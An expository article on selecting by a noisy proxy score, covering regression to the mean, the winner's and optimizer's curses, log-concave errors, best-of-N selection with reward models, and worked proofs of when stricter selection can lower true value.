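# Regression to the mean and true reversal when selecting on a proxy

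## Selecting on a proxy: definitions and a worked example

People who choose among candidates often cannot observe the quality they care about, so they rank the candidates on something they can measure, called a proxy. A university wants students who will do well in their degrees, and it admits them on an exam mark. Banks lend on credit ratings, and journal editors accept papers on referees' reports. Statisticians, economists and, more recently, machine-learning researchers have studied what happens when a selector applies stronger selection on a proxy, by taking a smaller share of the candidates or by searching a larger pool for the top scorer.

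Exams are imperfect, and some of the applicants with the best marks had a lucky day, so the admitted class will do less well than its marks suggest. It does not follow that a strict cut-off could give the university a worse class than a lenient one.

### Notation and the four outcomes

Write V for a candidate's true value, which the selector cares about and cannot see at the time of choice. The proxy score is U. In the simplest model U = V + X, where X is the error, the gap between score and true value. For the university, V might be the degree result an applicant would go on to earn, put on the same scale as the exam, while X takes in lucky questions, bad nights' sleep and expensive coaching. All three quantities vary from one candidate to the next, and E[ ] stands for an average over candidates. Three averages matter:

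- The baseline, E[V], is the expected true value of a candidate picked at random.
- The score curve, G(s) = E[V | U = s], is the expected true value of a candidate whose score is exactly s.
- The selected mean, M(t) = E[V | U ≥ t], is the expected true value of the candidates who score t or more.

Besides raising the cut-off t, another way to select harder is best-of-N, which means drawing N candidates, scoring them all and keeping the highest scorer. When engineers use it with language models, the model writes N answers to a question and a reward model (a second model trained to score answers in place of human or verified judgement) picks one. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) expresses the winner's expected true value as a weighted average of the score curve. The weights are given by N·u^(N−1), the density of the winner's percentile u among all possible scores, written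 as a fraction. This density concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. At N = 64 the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. The formula depends only on the ranking of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the expected value.

Harder selection can have four results. Under attenuation, also called regression to the mean, expected true value keeps rising, but by less than the score. At a plateau, expected true value stops changing. Under reversal, it is lower than it would be with milder selection, and under reversal below baseline, it is lower than it would be with random selection. Gui and colleagues obtain all four results from a model with a bounded true value by changing only how the error behaves. Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, is among those who have proved that reversal is possible.

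### A normal example

Let V and X be independent standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Annie Liang's lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), give the general rule that, for normal variables, the best forecast of true value is a weighted average of the baseline and the score. The weight on the score is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), the share of the variation in scores that comes from true value. Here the share is one half and the baseline is 0, so G(s) = s/2, and the selector should expect a candidate with a score of 2 to have a true value of 1.

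That forecast is an average over everyone who scores 2. Their true values are spread around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so about 8% of them have a true value of 2 or more, and another 8% have a true value below the average of the whole pool.

We now select using a cut-off score. The scores have variance 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41, and the formula for the mean of a normal tail gives the mean score of the selected group.

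| Share selected | Cut-off | Mean score | Mean true value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.81 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 3.29 | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.37 | 4.76 | 2.38 | 2.38 |

The last two columns agree because, with equal variances, a high score is on average half true value and half error. Both the shortfall and the true value therefore nearly double between the first row and the last, and someone who looked only at the shortfall would wrongly conclude that strict selection was going badly. Best-of-N selection behaves the same way. The higher-scoring of two candidates has an expected score of 0.80 and an expected true value of 0.40; for the highest-scoring of ten, the figures are 2.18 and 1.09.

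A noisier exam makes the forecast less accurate, but a higher score still predicts a higher true value. If the error has three times the variance of true value, a score of 2 predicts only 0.5, and a score of 4 predicts 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) conclude in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that when true value and error are independent and normal, expected true value always rises with the proxy. If it falls, at least one of those assumptions is wrong.

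Noise does lower the mean true value of the top 10%, from 1.75 with a perfect exam to 1.24 here. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, prove more generally that magnifying the error can never improve the selected group if the share of candidates selected stays the same. Because their theorem compares a better exam with a worse one at equal strictness, it doesn't settle whether reversal can occur when a single exam is used at two degrees of strictness.

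### The test for reversal

Raising a cut-off slightly removes the candidates right at it. Removing people from a group raises the group's average if they were below it and lowers the average if they were above it. (Lu and Smits use the same arithmetic when they note that excluding cases just below the selected mean raises that mean.) So raising the cut-off lowers M(t) exactly when the candidates at the cut-off are better on average than those the selector keeps, or G(t) > M(t).

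Calculus gives the same answer. Let f(t) be the density of scores at t and S(t) the share of candidates who score t or more. Then M(t) is the integral of G(s)f(s) from t upwards, divided by S(t), and differentiating gives

M′(t) = (f(t) / S(t)) × (M(t) − G(t)).

The first factor is positive wherever there are candidates, so the sign depends on the second. In the normal example, the cut-off for the top 10% is 1.81. A candidate with exactly that score has an expected true value of 0.91, while the average for the selected group is 1.24. In this example, the marginal candidate's expected true value is below the group's average at every cut-off, because the others selected have higher scores and a higher score always predicts a higher true value.

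For a case that goes the other way, suppose that 30 applicants score in the eighties and average 7 on some scale of true value. Another 10 score 90 or more but average only 5, because several of them saw the exam in advance. With the cut-off at 80, the class of 40 averages 6.5. Raising the cut-off to 90 excludes the better group and lowers the average to 5. This is a reversal, but if the whole applicant pool averages 4, the university still does better than it would by admitting applicants at random. It would do worse than random admission if the pool averaged 6.

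This depends on how the candidates at the cut-off compare with everyone above them taken together, so a dip in the score curve is not enough to cause it. Suppose three groups of equal size have true values averaging 6, 5 and 8, in ascending order of score. The curve falls from the first group to the second, yet dropping the first group raises the overall average from 6.33 to 6.5. If G never falls, M never falls either, because no candidate above the cut-off has a lower forecast than those at it.

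### Regression to the mean and the two curses

The idea of attenuation goes back to Francis Galton. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents, after multiplying women's heights by 1.08 to put the sexes on one scale. On the whole, the children deviated from the average height two-thirds as much as the mean of their parents did. Galton's explanation was that children also inherit from remoter, more ordinary ancestors, which dilutes their parents' contribution. But his table also showed that the parents of an unusually tall man deviated only one-third as much as he did. Dilution by ancestors can't explain this, so Stephen Senn's *Francis Galton and regression to the mean* (2011) describes the effect as statistical, not genetic. Galton did not mistake the effect for a reversal. He warned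 readers that it did not disprove the common belief that gifted couples are more likely than mediocre ones to have gifted children.

Senn shows how easily the effect is mistaken for a real change. He simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 people on two occasions, with no treatment in between and a correlation of just under 0.8 between the readings. On the first occasion, 285 of them exceeded the usual threshold for hypertension. On the second, their average was more than 2 mmHg lower. A doctor who had called back only those patients would have seen an improvement, although the population had not changed.

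Economists know attenuation in auctions as the winner's curse. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the idea to three oil engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who wrote in 1971 about bidding for drilling rights. The rights are worth much the same to every company, but the companies' estimates differ, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win. Thaler distinguishes an outright loss, where the winner pays more than the tract is worth, from a milder version, where the winner may still profit but gets less than it expected. In one experiment he reports, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The average guess at a jar's value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Even an outright loss is not a reversal in the sense used here, because the jar is worth $8 whoever wins it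 and however much they pay.

The optimizer's curse is the same phenomenon without an auction. The term seems to come from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which considers a decision maker with an unbiased but noisy estimate of the value of each of several options. On average, the option with the highest estimate is worth less than its estimate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The highest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for the truly best option, and the chosen option is worth at most as much as the truly best one. So the overestimate for the chosen option is at least as large as the error in the estimate for the truly best one, which averages zero.

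Smith and Winkler's first example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, has three options that are all worth exactly 0 and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment (the estimate minus the true value) is also 0.85. With ten options it is 1.54. Choosing the highest estimate loses nothing here, since every option is worth the same. When the options differ, choosing by estimate helps. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, against 33% for a random pick. The average disappointment is still 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction (their original paper had 0.22 because of a simulation error). *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, attributes the problem to the naive estimate of how well the optimizer's decisions will turn out,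 not to the decisions themselves.

Both curses are overestimates of the thing chosen. Smith and Winkler correct them by combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which in the normal example means replacing every score s with s/2. The forecasts are then right on average, and the ranking and the choice stay the same, at least when all the errors have the same spread. To deal with reversal, a selector has to pass over some of the top scorers instead.

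### Light and heavy tails

The effect of selecting on a proxy depends heavily on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given size falls at least exponentially as that size grows, meaning that each equal step outwards cuts the remaining probability by at least some fixed factor. It is heavy-tailed if the probability falls more slowly. The normal distribution is light-tailed. A common heavy-tailed example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks much like a normal curve in the middle.

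When both error distributions are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a normal error exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws and exceeds 10 about once in 10²³. A t-distributed error exceeds 5 about once in 620 draws and exceeds 10 about once in 4,800, so errors above 10 are only about eight times rarer than errors above 5.

If V is still standard normal, a score of 3 predicts a true value of about 1.5 under either kind of error, but a score of 10 predicts 5 under normal error and about 0.4 under heavy-tailed t-distributed error. With normal error, a score of 10 is most likely to come from a large true value and a large error together. With t-distributed error, a single enormous error is far more likely than that combination, so we learn little about the candidate from the score.

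Many of the proofs assume log-concavity, a slightly stricter condition than light tails. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upward, as is true of the normal distribution. Every log-concave density is light-tailed, but a light-tailed density with two separate humps is not log-concave.

### Goodhart's law, and choosing as opposed to training

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, usually appears in the form Gao and colleagues quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own 1975 version was that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) reproduce this version in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* before sorting the law's modern meanings into types.

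Pressure can mean choosing among existing candidates or changing them. If a university picks from applicants who have already sat the exam, a stricter cut-off leaves the baseline and the score curve unchanged and only changes which part of the curve the university draws on. If the university announces next year's cut-off in advance, schools will start teaching to the exam. Next year's applicants will be different people with different preparation, and the score curve estimated from this year's applicants may no longer describe them. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selection from intervention in this way and point out that intervening can break the link between proxy and goal in ways that selecting cannot.

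The same distinction applies in machine learning. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) separates choosing among a model's outputs from adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and from rewriting its standing instructions. In best-of-N, the unaltered model writes every answer, and selection can make any given answer at most N times as likely as before. If the model produces an exploit once in a million tries, the exploit will turn up at most once in ten thousand when N is 100. Training has no such limit, and behaviour that was once extremely rare can become routine. In reinforcement learning, where an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model towards higher-scoring answers, each step starts from the model the previous step produced, as Gao and colleagues note.

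Breeding falls between the two. Each round is a plain selection, but the survivors produce the next round's candidates, so the pool changes even though no individual is altered. A theorem about M(t) applies to each round on its own. Over many rounds, or over a course of training, it holds only to the extent that the new candidates still follow the old score curve.

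## Proofs that harder selection cannot lower expected value

Raising the cut-off cannot lower the selected mean M(t) if the score curve G(s) never falls. Proofs that rule out reversal therefore rely on conditions under which a higher score never predicts a lower true value.

### The monotone likelihood ratio property

Let f(s | v) be the density of scores among candidates whose true value is v. The scores have the monotone likelihood ratio property if, for any two true values v₂ > v₁ and any two scores s₂ > s₁,

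f(s₂ | v₂) / f(s₂ | v₁) ≥ f(s₁ | v₂) / f(s₁ | v₁).

A score's frequency among better candidates, divided by its frequency among worse ones, must never fall as the score rises. Suppose 20% of better candidates score in the eighties and 10% in the nineties, compared with 5% and 1% of worse candidates. Scores in the nineties are rarer in both groups, but the ratio rises from 4 to 10.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an applicant is strong are the odds before the exam multiplied by this ratio. With equal numbers of strong and weak applicants, these odds are 4 to 1 for a mark in the eighties and 10 to 1 for a mark in the nineties. When the property holds for every pair of true values, a higher score never moves the odds towards the lower value in any pair. For any standard c, the odds of each value above c against each value below it therefore stay the same or improve as the score rises, so the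 share of candidates who exceed c cannot fall. Since this is true for every c, the average cannot fall either, so neither G nor M ever falls.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that a higher signal is better news whatever the recipient believed beforehand if and only if the strict version of the property holds. He proved the same result for signals known only to lie within a band, which covers cut-offs directly. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* points out that the score curve can rise without the property for a particular distribution of true values, so a failure of the property makes reversal possible but not certain. Lagziel and Lehrer (2019), in *A Bias of Screening*, state that stricter screening can lower the average only if the property fails.

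Even then, the selected mean can fall below the baseline only if the error depends on true value. If the error is independent of true value, a better candidate is always at least as likely as a worse one to clear a given cut-off or win a best-of-N contest.

Raising a low cut-off also cannot reduce the selected group's mean true value if the independent error has a maximum size. Suppose the baseline is 50 and the error never exceeds 10 points either way. Anyone who scores under 40 must then have a true value below 50, while the selected group averages at least 50, so excluding that person cannot lower the group's mean. Lagziel and Lehrer use this argument to show that raising a cut-off never lowers the selected mean while the cut-off stays below the baseline minus the largest error. They also prove that no increase in the cut-off can lower the selected mean by more than the full width of the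 error's range, which is 20 points here.

### Independent error with a log-concave density

When U = V + X and the error is independent of true value, a candidate worth v scores s exactly when the error is s − v. So f(s | v) = p(s − v), where p is the density of the error. A score of 3 could come from a candidate worth 1 with an error of 2, or from a candidate worth 0 with an error of 3. For a score of 4, the errors would have to be 3 and 4. The higher score shifts the odds toward the better candidate if the density falls by a larger factor between errors of 3 and 4 than between errors of 2 and 3.

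If the error's density p is log-concave, the slope of log p never increases, so each further unit of error divides the density by at least as large a factor as the one before. For a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, going from 2 to 3 divides the density by about 12 and going from 3 to 4 divides it by about 33, so the odds in favour of the better candidate grow.

The argument requires nothing of the distribution of V except that it has an average. True values can be skewed, bunched, or limited to two possibilities. Zou (2025), in *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof*, states that shifting a density left and right produces a family with the monotone likelihood ratio property if and only if the density is log-concave. Gui and colleagues show that for every smooth, positive error density that is not log-concave, some pair of true values makes the score curve fall somewhere.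 A selector who knows nothing about the distribution of V therefore cannot rely on a weaker condition on the shape of the error.

Milgrom's example about pay shows that the property can fail even when the error is independent and strictly bounded. A venture's profit is the agent's effort, between 0 and 0.9, plus a random term of either 0 or 1. A profit of 0.9 means the effort was 0.9, but a profit of 1.0 means the effort was 0. If effort is uniformly distributed, the mean effort of ventures above a cut-off of 0.5 is 0.53, and raising the cut-off to 0.9 lowers it to 0.45.

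The normal, exponential, uniform, logistic and extreme-value distributions all have log-concave densities, but the heavy-tailed Pareto and Cauchy distributions do not. An error often has several sources, and if the errors from each are independent and log-concave, their sum is also log-concave. For example, an exam mark may contain one error from lucky questions and another from marking. *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (Saumard and Wellner, 2014) reviews this and related results.

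Mixing error distributions is different from adding errors, because a mixture can make expected value fall as the score rises. Suppose a careful marker, whose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, grades nine scripts in ten, and a careless one, whose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 3, grades the rest. With either marker alone, expected value would rise with the score. With both, the error density falls by a factor of 4.9 between errors of 2 and 3, but by a factor of only 2.2 between 3 and 4, because nearly all errors near 4 are the careless marker's. If half the candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0, the chance that a candidate is worth 1 falls from 83% at a score of 3 to 68% at a score of 4.

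If V also has a log-concave density, the same argument works with V and X exchanged, so the expected error also never falls as the score rises. Because the expected true value and the expected error add up to the score, each extra point of score raises the expected true value by between zero and one point, which is attenuation or, at the lower limit, a plateau. Saumard and Wellner trace the general theorem, which covers sums of any number of log-concave variables, to Bradley Efron in 1965.

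### The slope under normal error

For normal error there is an exact formula for the slope. Let σ² be the variance of the error. Among candidates who score s, the weight on true value v is proportional to the density of V at v times exp(−(s − v)² / 2σ²). Raising s by a small amount d multiplies that weight by about 1 + d(v − s)/σ², so weight moves from low values to high ones in proportion to v. When weights change in this way, the average changes by d times the covariance between V and (V − s)/σ². Since s is fixed, this covariance is just the variance of V divided by σ², which gives

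G′(s) = Var(V | U = s) / σ².

A variance is never negative, so the curve never falls. In the normal example with equal variances, the variance of true value at any given score is 1/2 and σ² is 1, which gives the slope of 1/2 found earlier. If V is 0 or 1 with equal probability and σ is 1, the curve is steepest at a score of 0.5, where its slope is 1/4. At a score of 5, V is 1 with a probability of 99%, which leaves little variance and a slope of about 0.01.

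*A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise* (2021) extends the formula to higher derivatives. The curvature of G depends on the skewness of true value among candidates with the same score, so G can steepen or flatten but cannot decrease.

Gui and colleagues have a version for other error densities. If ψ(x) is the rate at which log p falls as the error x grows, then G′(s) is minus the covariance between V and ψ(s − V) among candidates who score s. For a normal error, ψ(x) = x/σ², which rises steadily with x. For any log-concave density, ψ never falls as x grows. Among candidates with the same score, one with a higher true value has a smaller error, and so a value of ψ no higher than a worse candidate's. The covariance therefore cannot be positive.

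### From cut-offs to best-of-N

The weight N·u^(N−1) in the best-of-N formula comes from a short calculation. A candidate at percentile u wins if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N candidates could be the winner. Writing Q(u) for the expected true value at percentile u, and V_N for that of the winner,

V_N = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

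To find the effect of one more draw, Gui and colleagues compare the current winner with the newcomer. The extra draw changes the result only if the newcomer scores higher, in which case the selector gains or loses whatever Q gains or loses between the two percentiles. The jump passes over a given percentile u if the old winner is below it, with probability u^N, and the newcomer is above it, with probability 1 − u. Hence

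V_(N+1) − V_N = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

Here dQ(u) is the change in the score curve at u, and the weight on it is never negative. If the curve never falls, an extra draw cannot lower the winner's expected true value. The curve never falls when the error is independent and log-concave, so in that case increasing N never makes best-of-N worse.

Their shape-transfer theorem covers curves that fall somewhere, and states that as N grows, V_N cannot change direction more often than Q does. To see why in the single-peaked case, let Q rise up to percentile u* and fall after it, and divide the weights by u*^N, which doesn't affect the sign of the total. The weight on each rise or fall is now proportional to (u/u*)^N. As N grows, this shrinks for the rises, where u is below u*, and grows for the falls, where u is above u*. The total can therefore change from positive to negative but never back, so the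 selector can safely stop at the first N where another draw no longer helps. For curves with more turns, the proof adapts Descartes' rule of signs, which limits the number of positive roots of a polynomial by counting sign changes in its coefficients.

The leaked exam can serve as an example. Take the 30 applicants in the eighties who average 7 and the 10 higher scorers who average 5, and add 60 lower scorers who average 2.33, so that the baseline is 4. For draws from a very large pool with these proportions, and the same average throughout each group, the formula gives:

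| Candidates drawn (N) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's expected true value | 4.00 | 4.94 | 5.71 | 5.85 | 5.67 | 5.24 | 5.01 |

The curve by percentile rises once and then falls. The best-of-N value does the same, peaking at N = 6 and then falling towards 5.

Not every dip in the score curve has this effect. With the three equal groups worth 6, 5 and 8, the winner's expected true value is 6.33 for one draw, 6.78 for two and 7.15 for three, and it never falls as draws are added. The weight u^N (1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so a dip low in the ranking matters less as N grows.

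### Exponential error and the plateau

The exponential distribution is the boundary case of log-concavity. The logarithm of its density is a straight line, so each additional unit of error reduces the density by the same factor. Once every possible true value would need a positive error to produce the score, raising the score further makes each of these explanations less likely by the same factor. Their relative odds stop changing, so the score curve is flat.

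El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work this out for a true value spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error with rate λ, whose average is 1/λ. From a score of 1 upwards, the expected true value is constant at

1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ.

With an average error of 0.2 (λ = 5), the expected true value on the plateau is 0.81, against a baseline of 0.5. The plateau begins when the selector takes the top 20%, so taking the top 0.1% gives exactly the same expected true value. With an average error of 1, the plateau is only 0.58 and begins when the selector takes the top 63%.

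El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak form of Goodhart's law, because the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected candidates is zero but further selection does no harm. They also find that under normal distributions this correlation tends to zero, though very slowly, as selection gets harder. This decline does not imply reversal, because restricting the range of scores weakens the correlation even when the score curve is a straight upward line. In the equal-variance normal example, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 in the whole pool, 0.38 in the top 10% and 0.25 in the top 0.1%, yet the top 0.1% have nearly twice the mean true value of the top 10%.

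Several other distributions have tails like the exponential's. The Laplace distribution is exponential on each side of zero, and the logistic distribution's tails approach an exponential. Gui and colleagues show that if true value has an upper limit, all such errors make expected value level off above the baseline. For example, if half the candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and the error is Laplace with a scale of 1, the chance that a candidate is worth 1 never exceeds 73%, however high its score.

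With normal error, the winner's expected true value approaches its upper limit, but very slowly. For a uniformly distributed true value, Gui and colleagues find that the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log N), where N is the number of draws. Halving the gap means raising N to roughly its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. Someone comparing a few practical values of N might have trouble telling this slow rise from a plateau. With heavy-tailed error, the proportional drop in probability density for each extra unit of error shrinks towards zero, and the proof fails.

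### Whether a noisier proxy is worse

Lu and Smits vary the size of the error instead of the strictness of selection, and their answer depends on what stays fixed meanwhile.

If the share of candidates selected is fixed, reducing noise never makes the selected group worse. It raises the chance of selection for candidates above some level of true value and lowers it for those below, so places pass from worse candidates to better ones. The share of selected candidates who meet any given standard therefore rises or stays the same, as does their average true value. This holds for any relationship between the error and true value.

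If the cut-off stays fixed instead, noise changes how many applicants get in, and more noise can raise their mean true value. Suppose true values are standard normal and the university admits everyone who scores above −1.64. A perfect exam would admit 95% of applicants, with a mean true value of 0.11. An exam with independent normal error of standard deviation 1.68 would admit only 80%, with a mean true value of 0.18.

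The noise has made admission stricter. Most applicants are above such a low cut-off, so more applicants fall below it through bad luck than rise above it through good luck, and many of those who fall below it are worse than average. A perfect exam that also admitted 80% of applicants would give a mean of 0.35.

For independent normal variables, Lu and Smits prove that any noise lowers the selected mean unless the noise-free selection rate is above about 79.95%. Above that rate, adding noise raises the mean until the actual selection rate has dropped to 79.95%, and then lowers it. Selective admissions, which accept only a small minority, are therefore far outside the range in which noise appears to help. When the error is positively correlated with true value, a small amount of noise raises the mean at any noise-free rate above 50%.

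The selected mean is a poor measure of an exam used in this way. Lu and Smits propose a loss that counts every mistaken admission and rejection, weighted by how far the candidate's true value is from the cut-off. Magnifying the error can only add mistakes, so this loss never falls as noise increases. In the example it rises from zero to 0.21 per applicant, even though the admitted class has a higher average.

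### Overestimates, missed candidates and checks on the error

The optimizer's curse can still occur when the score curve rises. If the error is independent and averages zero, the selected candidates' scores are too high on average, or at best correct.

A high score does not always overestimate the true value. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (Vaeth, 2025) builds on a 2012 result by Chambers and Healy. The expected true value is guaranteed to lie between the baseline and the score only if true value and error both have symmetric, single-peaked distributions. If candidates are worth either 0 or 10 and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a candidate who scores 7 is almost certainly worth 10, so the score is almost certainly 3 points too low. Vaeth shows that if both densities are symmetric and log-concave, magnifying the error moves the expected true value at every score towards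 the baseline or leaves it unchanged.

Selection also misses many of the best candidates. In the equal-variance normal example, the top 10% by score includes only about 47% of the top 10% by true value. Selecting a smaller share raises the average true value of those chosen but still leaves out strong candidates whose exam scores were too low.

The results above about the score curve depend on the error, which selectors rarely observe directly. One check is to take candidates who turned out to have the same low true value and plot the logarithm of the share who exceed each score. If the error is independent and log-concave, the plot is straight or bends downwards because, as Zou proves, the share above each level inherits log-concavity from the density. If the plot flattens out at high scores, the assumption is wrong. Gui and colleagues recommend this kind of plot for the scores that reward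 models give to incorrect answers, noting that overall measures of accuracy cannot show how the tail behaves.

Past improvement from best-of-N is weaker evidence. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores changes the winner's expected true value by at most N·δ times the range of true values. If the score curve collapses only in the top 1 in 100,000 scores, the effect at N = 100 is at most 0.1% of that range, which is too small for most tests to detect. At N = 1,000,000, however, the winner almost always comes from the defective part. Whether the error is independent of true value needs a separate check, because even normally distributed error can cause a reversal if its spread varies with true value.

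## Proofs that harder selection can lower expected value when the error is independent

A stricter cut-off can select worse candidates even when the error is independent of true value, symmetric around zero and limited in size. Lagziel and Lehrer illustrate this with a journal editor who accepts papers based on referees' ratings. The quality scale has 12 points, with C+ at 6, B- at 7, B+ at 9, A- at 10 and A+ at 12. Of the submitted papers, 10% deserve a C+, 40% a B-, 40% a B+ and 10% an A-. Referees rate a paper correctly 80% of the time. Otherwise they miss by exactly two grades, up or down with equal probability.

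| Lowest rating accepted | Share published | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 8.00 |
| B+ | 49% | 9.02 |
| A- | 13% | 9.69 |
| A | 5% | 9.20 |
| A+ | 1% | 10.00 |

Out of every 100 papers, 13 receive an A- or better. Eight are accurately rated A- papers, four are overrated B+ papers and one is an overrated A- paper. Raising the cut-off to A lowers the mean quality, because it removes the eight accurately rated papers, which are better than the average of the five that remain. Raising it again to A+ removes the four B+ papers, because they would need an error of three grades to earn an A+ and referees never err by that much. Only the overrated A- paper remains, so the mean rises to 10.

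The error is not log-concave, because a rating can be off by two grades but never by one. An A rating can therefore come from a B+ paper but never from an A- paper.

The editor would do best to accept papers rated A- or A+ and reject those rated A. If she must use a cut-off, extra noise can help. In *Screening Dominance*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2022) prove that adding a two-valued random term to the scores sometimes improves selection by cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is A and the editor tosses a coin for every paper, adding a grade for heads and subtracting one for tails. Papers rated A+ still get in, and papers rated A or A- get in on heads. The mean quality of published papers rises from 9.20 to 9.71. This is consistent with Lu and Smits's theorem about noise, which concerns magnifying the existing error at a fixed acceptance rate.

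### An error for every bounded true value

Lagziel and Lehrer prove that harder selection can also lower the expected value for any true value that varies between a lower and an upper limit. For each such true value, there is a symmetric, independent error and a pair of cut-offs such that the lower cut-off selects candidates whose mean true value is as close to the maximum as one likes, while the higher cut-off selects a group no better on average than a random one.

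Suppose true value lies between 0 and 1, with no candidate worth exactly 1. Let the error be +1 or −1 with a small probability δ/2 each, and zero otherwise. With the cut-off at 1, everyone with an error of +1 passes and no accurately scored candidate does. Since the error is independent of true value, those who pass are a random sample of the pool, so their mean true value is the baseline. If the cut-off is lowered slightly to 1 − c, accurately scored candidates worth at least 1 − c also pass. As δ shrinks, they make up nearly all of those selected, so the selected mean approaches the mean of candidates worth at least 1 − c. If some candidates are worth exactly 1, the same result follows from making the errors slightly larger than 1 and raising the cut-off to match.

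With a uniformly distributed true value and δ = 1%, a cut-off of 0.9 selects 10.4% of candidates, with a mean true value of 0.93. Raising the cut-off to 1 selects 0.5%, and the mean falls to 0.50, even though the correlation between score and true value across the whole pool is 0.94. Raising it further increases the mean again, to 0.95 at a cut-off of 1.9, because everyone above 1 has the same error of +1, so among them a higher score means a higher true value.

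Lagziel and Lehrer point out that such a reversal also adds risk for a lender. The lower cut-off selects borrowers who are nearly all close to the top, while the higher one selects a group with the same average and spread as the whole pool.

An error that is usually zero and occasionally enormous may look contrived, so Lagziel and Lehrer also give milder examples. In one, the error has a continuous distribution. It nearly always falls in a narrow band around zero, and otherwise it is spread evenly over a wider range. Raising the cut-off from the maximum true value to just above the band lowers the expected value of those selected. High accuracy contributes to this drop because it means that the candidates scoring near the maximum, whom the higher cut-off excludes, are mostly very good.

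Another version applies to any true value and error that take finitely many values. If the range of the error exceeds the gap between neighbouring true values, multiplying all errors by a suitable factor below 1 produces a reversal. In the editor's case, suppose the errors shrink from 2 grades to 1.9. The A- papers that referees underrate then score 8.1, and no other papers have that score. Raising the cut-off from 8.1 to just above it therefore excludes only those papers, and the mean true value falls from 9.04 to 9.02. The conditions for a reversal are surprisingly weak, but this proof doesn't show that the reversal will be large.

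Sometimes the scores contain all the information the selector needs, but a cut-off doesn't use it. In another of Lagziel and Lehrer's examples, true value is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and the error is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. A cut-off of 0 selects everyone whose error was positive, and their mean true value is 0, the same as under random choice. Accepting scores from −0.5 to 0 and from 0.5 to 1 selects exactly the candidates with positive true values.

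### Reversals at every standard

Chambers and Healy (2011), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior*, start from the distribution of true values, whereas Milgrom started from the way of scoring. For any bounded distribution, they find a way of scoring under which the share of candidates whose true value exceeds any given level is no larger at some higher score than at a lower one, and is smaller at some levels. The average is therefore lower at the higher score, with no offsetting gain at any level.

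Heinsalu extends this from exact scores to cut-offs, using one error distribution that works for every distribution of true values spanning the interval from 0 to 1. The error is uniform between 0 and 1 with probability two-thirds, and exactly 2 otherwise. A candidate worth v clears a cut-off of 1 with probability (1 + 2v)/3, rising from one-third for the worst candidates to certainty for the best. Clearing a cut-off of 2 takes an error of 2, which every candidate has a one-third chance of getting. Raising the cut-off from 1 to 2 therefore makes selection independent of true value. If true values are uniform, the mean true value of the selected candidates falls from 0.58 to 0.50.

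Reversals at every standard are harder to produce than reversals of the average. Heinsalu shows that when true values fill an interval, such a reversal requires the error to have a wider range than the true values. If the error's range is narrower, a higher score either rules out some low true values or makes some higher ones possible, so it cannot be worse news at every standard.

### Three kinds of tail

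With more familiar error distributions, the result depends on the tail. Gui and colleagues work this out for an independent error and a true value with limits at both ends. Let λ be the value that their ψ(x), the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls, approaches for very large errors. Gui and colleagues prove that as the score s grows,

G(s) → E[V·e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

The right-hand side is an average of true values in which a candidate worth v has weight e^(λv). There are three possibilities:

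- If λ is infinite, as for normal error, all the weight moves to the largest true values and G approaches the maximum.
- If λ is finite but positive, as for Laplace and logistic error, better candidates keep a fixed advantage, which gives the plateau.
- If λ is zero, as for Student's t, Pareto and log-normal error, every candidate has the same weight and G returns to the baseline.

Comparing two explanations of an extreme score shows where the weights come from. A candidate worth one unit more needs one unit less error to reach the same score, and the smaller error is more probable by a factor of about e^ψ. Under normal error, this factor grows without limit as the error grows. For Student's t with ν degrees of freedom, ψ is about (ν + 1)/x for large errors, so an error of 99 is hardly more likely than an error of 100, and a score of 100 gives almost no reason to think that the candidate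 is good.

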